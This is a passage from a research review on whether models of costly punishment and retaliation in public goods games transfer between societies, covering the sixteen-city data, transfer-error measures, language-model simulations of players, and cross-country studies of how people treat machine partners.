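Some researchers ask an ordinary language model what a person would do instead of using recordings. The sample is then whoever wrote the text the model learned from. People write a great deal about revenge and resentment, so a language model, unlike the *Overcooked* clone, can predict punishment without having seen a punishment game. But how often people write about revenge is a poor guide to how often students in a particular city would pay to take it.

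*Which Humans?* (Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues, 2023), the best-known evidence of a cultural slant, compared the answers OpenAI's GPT gave to survey questions with those of people in many countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (r = −0.70). Cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in countries' similarity to GPT. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure doesn't describe the ones people use now. Answering survey questions is also different from playing a game for money.

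In 2025, the economists Augusto Gonzalez-Bonorino, Monica Capra and Emilio Pantoja tried to get more varied behaviour out of language models by creating "synthetic cultural agents", language models that each play someone from a particular society. The agents played the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which one player simply decides how much to give another. Their behaviour varied between societies and broadly resembled that of real people where there was data to compare.

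That is encouraging, but the agents may partly have repeated known findings, because researchers had already published the results for the real societies and language models learn from published text. Simulating a society that nobody has studied would be more useful to a developer, but there would be no results to check the agents against. The two games also involve only two players. Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game is a form of costly punishment, but neither game shows whether someone would punish the most generous member of a group.

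Two tests in 2026 included punishment in a group game. In one, adding punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine language models tested. In the other, some models punished high contributors. Language models can therefore produce the kind of behaviour that is missing from the *Overcooked* recordings.

This doesn't make them good models of people in Athens or Muscat. The models in these tests behaved differently from each other under the same rules, so replacing one with another could change a developer's prediction for the same group of people. Finding out whether any of them matches a real population would require comparing its choices, including whom it punished and after what behaviour, with those of people from that population who played the same game.

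## How a model fitted to one population mispredicts retaliation in another

No published study appears to have fitted a model of punishment to one society and tested how well it predicted retaliation in another. Any estimate of the error must therefore be inferred from separate findings, mainly the sixteen-city data, a study of risky choices and a few bargaining experiments.

### Three sources of error

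Suppose developers fit a partner model to students in Boston and use it with students in Athens. The Athens students may face different situations, respond differently to the same situation, or do something the model has no term for.

Players can face different situations under the same rules, because much of each player's situation depends on what the others do. Contributions were so much higher in Boston than in Athens that the Boston data probably contain few groups in which nearly everyone contributed little. Differences in the rules can also matter a lot. In the games run by Alsobay and colleagues, the rules determined whether punishment raised or lowered a group's earnings.

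Statisticians call a change in situations covariate shift and a change in responses model shift. Anyone with data from both populations can separate the two. Let $p_A(x)$ be how often situation $x$ occurs in population A, and $m_A(x)$ how much people there punish in that situation. The difference in average punishment between populations B and A is then

$$\bar m_B-\bar m_A=\underbrace{\sum_x \left[p_B(x)-p_A(x)\right]m_A(x)}_{\text{different situations}}+\underbrace{\sum_x p_B(x)\left[m_B(x)-m_A(x)\right]}_{\text{different responses}}$$

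Fu and Putterman's figures allow this split for one situation, in which the target gave less than the group average but at least as much as the potential punisher. In the eight least antisocial pools, this situation made up 5.8% of all opportunities and players punished in 16.5% of those cases, or about 1.0% of all opportunities. In the eight most antisocial pools, it made up 11.8% and players punished in 28.5% of those cases, or about 3.4% of all opportunities.

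Now take a model fitted to the least antisocial pools and tell it how often the situation arises in the others. It would predict 11.8% × 16.5%, or about 1.9%. Situations therefore account for roughly 40% of the difference, and the model would miss the remaining 60%, which comes from responses. (The split depends on the starting point. For a model fitted to the most antisocial pools and used in the others, situations would account for about 70%.)

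A model with no term for a behaviour will miss it however often it occurs. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, distinguishes two reasons why a model predicts poorly. It may fail to capture a relationship between its inputs and the outcome, or the inputs may not contain enough information. The cloned *Overcooked* cook lacks the information to predict revenge because it receives only the current state of the kitchen, not what happened earlier. A model that draws a straight line from contribution to punishment has a useful input but fails to capture the relationship, since the Prague students punished both the lowest and the highest contributors more than those in between. A developer can correct the straight-line model by changing its formula, but changing the cook's formula would not help without additional inputs.

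Language models can appear to retaliate when they do not. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had six sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5 play the game from the sixteen-city experiment. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and gave in the next was close to zero at every size, between −0.13 and 0.12. Yet three of the six sizes gave more punishment to players who had contributed more, which might look like revenge by free riders. In two of the three, this pattern was even stronger in the first round, when no player had yet been punished.

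Teo compares the pattern to antisocial punishment in people, but the resemblance is weak. People who contributed more did not receive more punishment in any of the sixteen cities. The models are also small by current standards, and a larger one might retaliate. But a developer who checked only how much a simulated player punished contributors could easily mistake automatic punishment for retaliation, and would then predict punishment in the wrong rounds.

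### Why Boston's data cannot show how people punish in Athens

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* classifies only about eight of the 56 students in Boston as punishing contributors. Anything a model learns from the Boston data about when people punish contributors depends on those eight students.

A larger sample from Boston would help only with predictions about Boston. Students in Boston could behave in exactly the same way whether students in Athens punish contributors all the time or never, so no analysis of the Boston data would let a developer determine which is true.

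More data from the same population could make a developer overconfident. If nobody punishes a contributor in 1,000 independent opportunities, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.3%, and with 10,000 opportunities it falls to about 0.03%. The lower limit still applies only to the population that supplied the data.

Testing the model on more people from Boston wouldn't reveal that it mispredicts antisocial punishment elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that people punish contributors in 1% of cases in Boston and 30% in another population, and that the model always predicts zero. Its mean squared error in Boston is 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for the best constant prediction, 1%, so leaving out antisocial punishment barely increases the error. In the other population, the model's error is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the best constant there. A fitting method that penalizes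 complexity, as many do, would probably drop a term for antisocial punishment because it improves the fit so little in Boston.

Liang describes a measure called completeness that has the same limitation. It is the share of the possible improvement over a naive baseline that a model achieves:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

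Each $E$ is a prediction error, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error any model could achieve with the same inputs. Completeness is 0.25 if the baseline's error is 10, the model's error is 9 and the best possible error is 6. A model fitted to people in Boston could score close to 1 without any term for antisocial punishment, because there is so little of it there.

A developer who uses data from Boston to predict behavior in Athens has to assume something about how the two populations differ, for instance that antisocial punishment rises as the rule of law weakens. But the Boston data cover only one level of the rule of law, so estimating the size of that effect requires data from other places.

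### Measuring the error in a new population

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, define three measures of how well a model predicts people it was not fitted to. (Isaiah Andrews, the first author, is not the Andrews who reanalysed the sixteen-city data.) Write $f_A$ for a model fitted to population A, and $e(f_A,B)$ for its average error on data from population B. The measures are

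$$\text{transfer error}=e(f_A,B)$$

$$\text{normalized transfer error}=\frac{e(f_A,B)}{\min_{g}\,e(g_B,B)}$$

$$\text{transfer deterioration}=\frac{e(f_A,B)}{e(f_B,B)}$$

$f_B$ is the same kind of model refitted to population B. The minimum in the second formula is the lowest error any of the compared models achieves after being fitted to B.

Suppose a model fitted to Boston data mispredicts Athens contributions by 6 tokens on average. The same kind of model, refitted to Athens data, is off by 4 tokens, and the best available model fitted to Athens data is off by 3. The transfer error is 6 tokens, the normalized transfer error is 2 (6/3), and the transfer deterioration is 1.5 (6/4).

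Normalizing accounts for some populations being harder to predict than others. Transfer deterioration shows how much a developer would gain by collecting local data, but it is a poor measure of the model's accuracy. For example, a model that misses by 10 tokens everywhere, even after refitting, has a transfer deterioration of 1. Both ratios also slightly overstate the loss, because they compare an error on new data with an error on data used for fitting.

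### The test on risky choices

Andrews and colleagues tried these measures on 44 groups of participants from 14 economics papers. For lotteries with two possible prizes, participants had named the sure amount of money they considered equally good.

Two of the models came from economic theory. Expected utility theory assumes that people weight the value of each prize by its probability. Cumulative prospect theory also allows for people distorting probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. The other two were general machine-learning methods, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

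When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the models within the same group, the machine-learning methods had lower errors than the theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small, as prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than the random forest's.

The ranking changed when a model was fitted to one group and tested on another. Across all pairs of groups, leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of results, normalized transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both could transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse.

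A further test suggests that a partner model based on a theory of behaviour is no safer in a new society than one based on machine learning. One of the 14 papers had collected data in 30 countries. Participants in 29 of them valued the same 27 lotteries, and those in the other valued 23 of the 27. When Andrews and colleagues used only these countries, the ranges of transfer error for theory and machine learning were indistinguishable. Prospect theory and the random forest still differed somewhat on the two ratios, but their ranges were closer than before.

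Andrews and colleagues explain why with a small example. One group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and both expected utility theory and a decision tree can fit this answer perfectly. A second group values the same lottery at $4, but both models still predict $3 and miss by $1. A third group is offered a new lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11, because it relates the value of a lottery to its prizes. The tree contains no information about other lotteries, so it predicts $3 again and misses by $8.

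Theory therefore helps when a model has to extrapolate to new situations, but not when people respond differently to a familiar one. The full data fit this explanation. The random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's when every lottery in the training data had the same two prizes, and about 1.4 times in all other cases.

Players in all sixteen cities followed the same rules, as in the 30 countries, but responded differently to similar contributions. A theory fitted to Boston could mispredict those responses as easily as any other model fitted there. But the players' own choices also put them in different situations. Low contributions were common in Athens and rare in Boston, and a good theory might help predict how players respond to them.

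A model based on the wrong theory can mispredict punishment in a new population. Inequality aversion, for instance, rules out most of the antisocial punishment that Thöni examined. A developer who fitted an inequality-aversion model to data from Boston would therefore get poor predictions of who punishes contributors in Athens, even if the model extrapolated well to low contributions.

Andrews and colleagues also show how to forecast the error in an unstudied population. With data from 44 groups, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of past transfer errors should contain the new error at least 81% of the time. With data from 16 pools, the same formula would guarantee only 68%. Even the largest error between any two of the 16 pools would be a safe upper limit for a new city only 88% of the time.

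These guarantees assume that the populations in the data are a random sample of those the model will be used on. Researchers don't choose cities at random, and a forecast based mainly on Western students could badly understate the error elsewhere. Prospect theory kept its advantage when Andrews and colleagues relaxed this assumption, but the ranges are less trustworthy without it.

### The closest tests across societies

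The nearest thing to a test on punishment uses the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer costs both players money. Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2014), in *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters*, modelled players from four cultures as pursuing several goals at once, such as their own gain, the other player's gain and the smaller of the two shares. The value of a choice $c$ is

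$$V(c)=\sum_j w_j\,v_j(c)$$

where $v_j(c)$ is how well the choice serves goal $j$ and $w_j$ is how much people in that culture care about it.

The researchers first set the weights by hand, using published scores for each country on traits such as individualism, but the results were not always realistic. They then estimated the weights from recorded behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their choices. In most cases, weights learned from one culture matched that culture's behaviour better than weights learned from another.

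This supports the idea that models lose accuracy when developers move them between societies. The failure of the hand-set weights also suggests that looking up Greece's scores may not be enough to adapt a Boston model to Athens. But an ultimatum game ends after the rejection, so the proposer cannot retaliate.

Repeated bargaining is closer to retaliation. In *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures*, Haim, Gal and colleagues had students in Lebanon, the United States and Israel trade coloured chips with a computer agent. Agreements were not binding, so players could promise chips and then not send them. The researchers trained models to predict whether people would accept offers and keep their promises. Models trained on one country generally did as well as or better than models trained on all three, despite having less data. The most useful inputs also differed between countries.

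Someone who breaks a promise in this game might be retaliating against the agent, but they also profit from it, because each chip left at the end is worth 5 points. A broken promise is therefore poor evidence about whether people would give up money to retaliate.

Misjudging people can greatly harm an agent's performance even without punishment. In *An adaptive agent for negotiating with people in different cultures*, Gal, Kraus and colleagues (2011) found that people in Lebanon outperformed the agent because they could exploit its high reliability.

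Predictions can also fail when a developer moves a model from one game to another. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote short profiles from records of past players, then asked a language model to play new games as people with those profiles. Their public goods data came from the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues. For new participants playing by new rules, a profile with one well-chosen trait gave more accurate predictions than no profile, but adding more traits brought no clear benefit. Profiles from a different type of game, such as bargaining, sometimes made the predictions worse than having no profile.

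For each simulated public goods game, Na and colleagues drew profiles only from games that had offered the same options for chat, reward and punishment. This was a sensible precaution, but it means they did not test whether a model could predict punishment by people it had seen only in games without punishment. The profiles and the new participants also came from the same experiment, so the study does not test whether predictions transfer between societies.

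Researchers could test this directly without new experiments by using the public data from Herrmann and colleagues. They could fit a model to each of the 16 pools and test its predictions of punishment in the other 15, for a total of 240 tests.

### A Boston forecast for Athens

The published city averages give a rough idea of how large the error can be. A simple partner model that predicts everyone will contribute the Boston average of 18.0 tokens, out of a maximum of 20, would overestimate the Athens average of 5.7 by 12.3 tokens.

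The transfer measures also depend on how much individual contributions vary within Athens. Suppose their standard deviation is 6 tokens. A model refitted to Athens would predict 5.7 tokens for everyone and have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 6 tokens. The Boston model's error would be $\sqrt{6^2+12.3^2}$, or about 13.7 tokens, so its transfer deterioration would be $13.7/6$, or about 2.3.

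Suppose an agent uses the Boston forecast and contributes all 20 of its tokens. It expects its three partners to add 54 tokens, which would make a pot of 74 and pay it 0.4 × 74 = 29.6 tokens before deductions. If the partners contribute the Athens average instead, the pot holds 37.1 tokens and the agent gets 14.84, about half of what it expected.

That error alone does not mean the agent should have contributed less. Keeping all its tokens would have earned it 12 more before deductions in either city, because each contributed token costs its owner 0.6 whatever the others do. A wrong forecast of average contributions matters when the agent decides whether to join the project or makes plans that depend on the expected income. When it decides how much to contribute, how people will react matters more.

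Each deduction point takes 3 tokens from the agent, so if its three partners assign it an average of $m$ points each, it loses another $9m$ tokens. One point from each partner would reduce its earnings from 14.84 to 5.84 tokens, and about 1.65 points from each would reduce them to zero.

Thöni's averages for Athens can be used to estimate $m$. Top earners there took an average of 4.03 tokens from each other player, and everyone else took 0.86. An agent that contributes everything while others give little will earn the least in its group. If its partners are one top earner and two others, it would lose about 5.8 tokens, so $m$ would be about 0.64. It would finish the round with about 9 tokens, less than a third of the 29.6 it had expected. This estimate is rough because the averages cover victims at all contribution levels.

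A sensible agent would lower its prediction of 18 tokens after seeing its partners contribute 6. Herrmann and colleagues found that, in the sixteen-city data, a group's contributions in the first round with punishment and the amounts of each kind of punishment in the group accounted for 60% of the variation in later contributions. Adding the city raised this only to 67%. An agent can't make full use of that result, because most of the punishment in the calculation happened during the same rounds as the contributions being predicted. But it suggests that the Boston forecast would do the most harm in the first round, before the agent has seen how its group behaves.

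### Deciding whether to punish a free rider

An agent can also use its partner model to decide whether to punish. Suppose it assigns one deduction point to a free rider. This costs it 1 token. Let $b$ be the lasting increase in the free rider's contribution per point, and $T$ the number of rounds left. The agent receives 0.4 of every contributed token, so it gains $0.4bT$. Let $r$ be the number of points it receives in return, each of which costs it 3 tokens. Punishing then pays if

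$$0.4\,bT>1+3r$$

The table shows what happens with five rounds left. The values of $b$ and $r$ are illustrations, not measurements from any city.

| $b$ | $r$ | Gain | Cost | Net result | Rounds needed to profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | +0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 19 |

An agent will punish if it believes the values in the top row, and it will lose tokens if it is wrong about either $b$ or $r$. With $b$ at 0.3, punishing a free rider could never gain the agent tokens overall in a ten-round game, even at the lower retaliation rate.

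Reasonable evidence suggests that $b$ varies this much. Fu and Putterman's adjusted estimates for low contributors were 0.93 in the eight least antisocial pools and 0.33 in the others. Those estimates cover only one round, so if the increase fades, punishing is profitable even less often than the table suggests. The formula also assumes that the free rider can give more and that nobody else reacts.

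An agent that cares about the group's total earnings should be more reluctant to punish, because it has to weigh 0.6 per extra contributed token against 4 per point, including any points given in retaliation. If the free rider hands out $R$ points in return, to whichever players, punishing helps the group only if

$$0.6\,bT>4+4R$$

This takes eight rounds with $b$ at 0.9 and no retaliation, and 23 rounds with $b$ at 0.3. In the situation shown in the top row of the table, the agent would therefore profit by 0.5 tokens but leave the group poorer overall.

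Much less is known about $r$, which also depends on whom the free rider suspects. Suppose the free rider assigns 0.3 points in retaliation, $b$ is 0.9 and five rounds remain. If the free rider targets one of the three other players at random, the agent can expect to receive 0.1 points on average and still gains overall. If the agent is the top contributor, and so the obvious suspect, it may receive all 0.3 points and lose 0.1 tokens overall.

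Herrmann and colleagues' test for revenge does not give a value for $r$, because it covers only punishment of contributors and ignores whether those contributors had punished anyone. A developer who used it to estimate $r$ would count punishment of players who had punished no one and miss retaliation against punishers who had contributed less than the person retaliating.

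## How people in different countries treat machine partners

The evidence on revenge and resentment comes from people punishing people. People may treat an agent differently if it joins a group openly as a machine. A partner model fitted only to games between humans would not capture any such difference, even if the data came from the same city as the agent's partners.

People tend to cooperate less when they believe their partner is a machine, which researchers call the machine penalty. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies comparing human partners with machine partners that performed equally well. People behaved less generously toward machines (a medium-to-large effect) and showed less moral concern, including less guilt (a small-to-medium effect). But they trusted machines about as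 much as they trusted humans. All the studies involved pairs, so they don't show what happens in groups.

The penalty also depends on the situation, and is clearest in games that people play once without communicating, according to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026). In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 participants played games with communication, some of them with language models that had a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, although they occasionally broke agreements made before the game, as people do. The cooperative agents drew less, so making an agent nicer does not reliably close the gap.

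### Japan and the United States

Most experiments on the machine penalty have used Western participants. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared 600 new participants in Japan with 604 participants in the United States from their earlier experiment. Each person played one of two games once, for money, with a human or an AI partner.

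In the trust game, the first player can end the game, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The other game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had cooperated with each other, so it was no worse a partner than a human. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

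| Role | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The clearest difference between the United States and Japan is among second players in the trust game, who already knew their partner had cooperated. American second players cooperated in return less than half as often with an AI as with a human. The drop in Japan was much smaller and not statistically significant, and the difference between the countries was significant (P = 0.006).

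The prisoner's dilemma gives weaker evidence. The American gap of 13 percentage points was significant only in a one-sided test planned in advance. The difference between the countries was not significant among participants who expected their partner to cooperate.

In both countries, people expected AI partners to cooperate about as often as human partners, and first players took the risk of cooperating with an AI at least as often as with a person. Fear of being exploited therefore does not explain why Americans exploited the AI.

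Japanese and American participants treated human partners similarly, with no significant difference in any role. A developer with data only from games between humans would therefore have had no reason to expect the two populations to treat an agent so differently.

After each game, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a human. In Japan, average guilt about exploiting an AI was 2.5, about the same as for exploiting a human. Japanese participants who exploited an AI were also angrier, more disappointed and less happy than Americans who did so.

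Karpus and colleagues suggest that these feelings may keep people in Japan from exploiting machine partners. They cite research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. But only participants who exploited their partner rated their own feelings, so the ratings are indirect evidence about why others did not.

The experiment is better evidence that the countries differ than that Japan has no machine penalty. Japanese second players still cooperated 10 percentage points less often with an AI than with a human. Karpus and colleagues calculated that, with the two games combined, they had only a 23% chance of detecting a penalty as large as the one they observed in Japan.

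The Japanese data are from June to August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and people may see AI differently now. The Japanese participants came from Yahoo! Crowdsourcing and the Americans from a different platform, so some of the difference could reflect who uses each site. The AI's points also benefited no human, unlike the earnings of an agent that represents a farmer. Nobody could punish, which is the most important limitation for questions about retaliation.

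An earlier study, de Melo and Terada's *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019), found no difference between the same two countries. In the study, 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either a human or a machine. The partner was always the same computer script, which defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. The partner's face was typical of one of the two countries and, in some versions, showed emotions.

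When the face was typical of the other country, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with supposed humans and 34% with supposed machines. The gap was no longer significant when the face expressed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. When the face was typical of the participant's own country, there was no gap. None of these results differed significantly between Japan and the United States.

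The two studies may disagree because a face and 20 rounds of play give people more to react to than a label does. De Melo and Terada also found only a small penalty, so a difference between countries would be hard to detect. A partner model that subtracted a fixed machine penalty for each country would have predicted behavior poorly in at least one of the two experiments.

### Punishing supposed machines

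Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, measured the machine penalty in a public goods game with punishment. The 1,988 participants were Mechanical Turk users in the United States. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups, with the same group size, tokens and multiplier as in the sixteen-city experiment.

All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. This deception separates the effect of the label from the effect of how real machines play. Depending on the version, players could pay 4 tokens to deduct 12 from another player, pay 4 to give another player 12, or choose between the two. Each token spent on punishment removed three, as in the sixteen-city experiment, but players could punish only in a fixed amount equal to four deduction points.

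The table shows how many fewer tokens people contributed when they thought their partners were machines (95% confidence interval), and how often they punished when they could.

| What players could see or do | Machine penalty, in tokens | Punishment of supposed humans | Punishment of supposed machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| See only the group total | 2.4 to 4.0 | – | – |
| See each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 | – | – |
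| Also reward | 2.2 to 5.9 | – | – |
| Also punish | 1.0 to 4.2 | 2% | 4% |
| Also reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 | 3% | 4% |

Punishment alone raised contributions but did not remove the machine penalty, which disappeared only when players could both reward and punish. Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. With rewards alone, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to cut their contributions, as if to test whether the rewards would continue. They stopped doing this when the others could also punish them.

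Players rarely punished anyone, but they punished supposed machines up to twice as often as supposed humans. If each of three partners punishes a player 4% of the time, the player loses about 1.4 tokens per round on average, compared with 0.7 at 2%. Punishment was so rare that Makovi and colleagues could not fit a statistical model to it, so the difference may be due to chance.

The difference, if real, may reflect more free riding in the groups of supposed machines rather than harsher treatment of machines. Contributions in those groups were lower when players could only punish. The published rates also combine punishment of low and high contributors, so they don't show whether anyone punished a supposed machine for being generous.

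### One machine in a group of people

An agent will often be the only machine in its group, as in the irrigation example. In some of Makovi and colleagues' groups, players believed that only one or two of their partners were machines. These groups contributed as much as groups whose players believed that all their partners were human.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found much the same with a real bot. They put three people and one bot in each group and told participants that the fourth player was either a human or an AI. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average. Participants had 100 tokens in each of ten rounds and could not punish.

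The 236 participants, recruited through Prolific, were more varied than those in most such experiments. The most common nationalities were South African (36%), British (19%) and American (15%), followed by Polish and Kenyan. The sample is too small to compare these countries.

The AI label changed average contributions by 0.4 tokens out of 100, and the 90% confidence interval ruled out a drop of more than about 4. The label also had no detectable effect on how participants treated a group member in a later prisoner's dilemma. About 19% of participants doubted what the researchers had told them about the group, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

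Mutzner and colleagues give two possible reasons for this. People may not treat a machine worse when most of their partners are human. Or the label may not have mattered because participants saw only the group's total contribution and could not tell what the AI had given. Participants in the mixed groups in Makovi and colleagues' experiment also saw only the total, so the results from those groups fit both explanations.

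A bargaining experiment makes the second explanation more plausible. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people in the United States bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value as time passed. Each group played ten rounds. All the players were human, but the screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, and players did not know their own label.

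In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human (£0.73 compared with £0.88). Most of the gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion, since AI-labelled players were part of the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds and human-labelled players in 88.2%. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind initially offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The earnings gap narrowed little, if at all, over the ten rounds.

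A human majority did not protect the AI here. The gap was almost twice as large in groups of two humans and one AI-labelled player as in groups of one human and two AI-labelled players. One of many differences between bargaining and contributing to a shared project is that in bargaining, players could single out the AI and offer it less. Players in the sixteen-city game can also single out the AI, by punishing it, so an agent in that game should not count on the equal treatment that Mutzner and colleagues found.

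Representing a person did not clearly help the AI either. Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the AI players were deciding on behalf of humans. The gap was £0.148 per round in those groups and £0.160 in groups where the AI was supposedly acting for itself. A modest difference remains possible, but the agent in the irrigation example could easily get its farmer a worse deal than the farmer would have got in person.

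### Would people punish a generous machine?

None of these experiments isolates antisocial punishment of machines, and there are reasons to expect that people would direct either less or more of it at machines than at each other.

People may retaliate less against a machine because they see less intention behind what it does. *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies* reports that participants given a placebo were less inclined to answer defection with defection when playing against a computer. They may have seen no deliberate betrayal to avenge, or no point in punishing a computer to change its behavior. Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people attributed less intention and responsibility to machines than to humans, which fits the first explanation.

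People can still want to punish machines. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged an AI, a robot or a human that had committed a legal offence. They wanted to punish the machines less than the human, with average ratings of 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the human. The cases were imaginary, and participants gave up nothing by choosing to punish.

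If low contributors punish generous people for making them look bad, they may also resent a generous program less, since they probably don't compare their own character with a program's. Players who care about rank may not mind finishing behind a machine, unless its earnings go to a neighbour. Nobody appears to have tested either idea in experiments that allow punishment.

Many people who would like to hurt a generous partner may hold back out of guilt or fear of retaliation, and both could be weaker with a machine. The American participants in Karpus and colleagues' experiment felt less guilt about exploiting an AI than a human. But exploiting the AI gained them money, whereas punishing a partner costs money, so people may not feel less guilt about punishing an AI. Makovi and colleagues argue that people worry less about starting a cycle of retaliation when they think their partner is a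 machine.

Other people may also do less to defend a machine. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) asked 1,985 people in the United States to decide repeatedly whether to give someone a token. They were slightly more forgiving of someone who had refused to help a bot (22% gave the token) than of someone who had refused to help another person (16%).

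Bots also earned less goodwill than people did by being generous. Participants gave their token to 68% of people who had helped another person, but to 43% of bots that had. An earlier experiment, reported in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, included third-party punishment, and bots again gained less trust than people did, both by helping others and by punishing. An agent that contributes a lot, or punishes free riders on behalf of the group, may therefore have fewer allies than a person who does the same.

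A simple formula shows how the opposing effects could combine. Let $m$ be the share of people who want to punish a generous partner and $h$ the share of those who hold back. The share who punish is then

$$m(1-h)$$

Suppose 40% of people in one society and 2% in another want to punish a generous human, but half of those people in each society hold back. The punishment rates are then 20% and 1%. The table shows what could happen if the partner were a machine. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any country.

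| Effect of the machine label | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 1% |
| Nobody holds back | 40% | 2% |
| Half as many people want to punish | 10% | 0.5% |
| Both changes | 20% | 1% |

If only the restraint disappears, punishment doubles in both societies, rising by 20 percentage points in the first and 1 in the second. Researchers studying the second society could easily miss the change or dismiss it as unimportant. The last row has the same rates as the first, so if an experiment finds no effect of the label, two large effects could have canceled out.

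The effects may also vary between countries. If people in Japan feel as guilty about harming machines as about harming humans, the label should weaken restraint less there than in the United States. No comparable evidence exists for Greece or Oman.

### No direct test in a high-punishment society

No published experiment appears to have let people in a society with high antisocial punishment pay to punish a machine that contributed at least as much as they did. The closest study, *Simple bots breed social punishment in humans* (2022), uses a mathematical model of a two-player game with bots and antisocial punishment, and has no human participants.

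| Study | Participants' countries | Could players single out a machine? | Could they pay to punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues | Japan, United States | Yes, it was the only partner | No |
| de Melo and Terada | Japan, United States | Yes, it was the only partner | No |
| Makovi and colleagues | United States | Only from other supposed machines | Yes, in some versions |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Mixed, mainly South Africa, United Kingdom, United States | No | No |
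| Godazgar and colleagues | United States | Yes | No, but they could exclude it |
| Harrell and Traeger | United States | Yes | No, but they could refuse to help it |

The only experiment in the table with costly punishment took place in the United States, where students punished contributors least in the 2008 experiment. Japan was not part of the 2008 experiment, so results from Japan cannot represent a society with high antisocial punishment.

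For a direct test, researchers could repeat the sixteen-city game in Athens or Muscat with a program as the fourth player, have it contribute generously, and tell half of the groups that it is a person. To separate revenge from resentment, they would need to check whether the players who punished the program had been punished before. Running the same test in Boston would show whether being told that the program is a person matters more in one society than in the other.

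High rates of antisocial punishment would also make the effect easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, researchers need about 2,300 independent decisions for each label. For a rise from 20% to 40%, they need about 80. A real experiment would need more in both cases, because decisions within a group affect each other.

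## Ways to make partner models less dependent on narrow samples

A developer whose agent will meet people unlike those in its training data has four main options: collect data in more societies, learn separate values for each group, let the agent revise its predictions during play, or have it choose actions that work tolerably well with several types of partner. No published study appears to have tried any of these options on antisocial punishment, but researchers have tried versions of them in other games, and simple calculations show roughly what each option would need if partners could punish.

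### Collecting punishment data in more societies

The obvious remedy is to record people in more places playing games with a punishment stage. Data on cooperation alone would be cheaper but a poor substitute. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* found that people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others and to keep cooperating over time, but that cooperation was uncorrelated with punishment overall. A model trained only on cooperation data could therefore learn precisely who contributes in Athens and still learn nothing about who punishes there.

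New data should also cover different rules, because Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment lowered earnings under some rules and raised them under others. Researchers who tested a single set of rules in 50 countries would learn how the countries differ under those rules, but little about other games.

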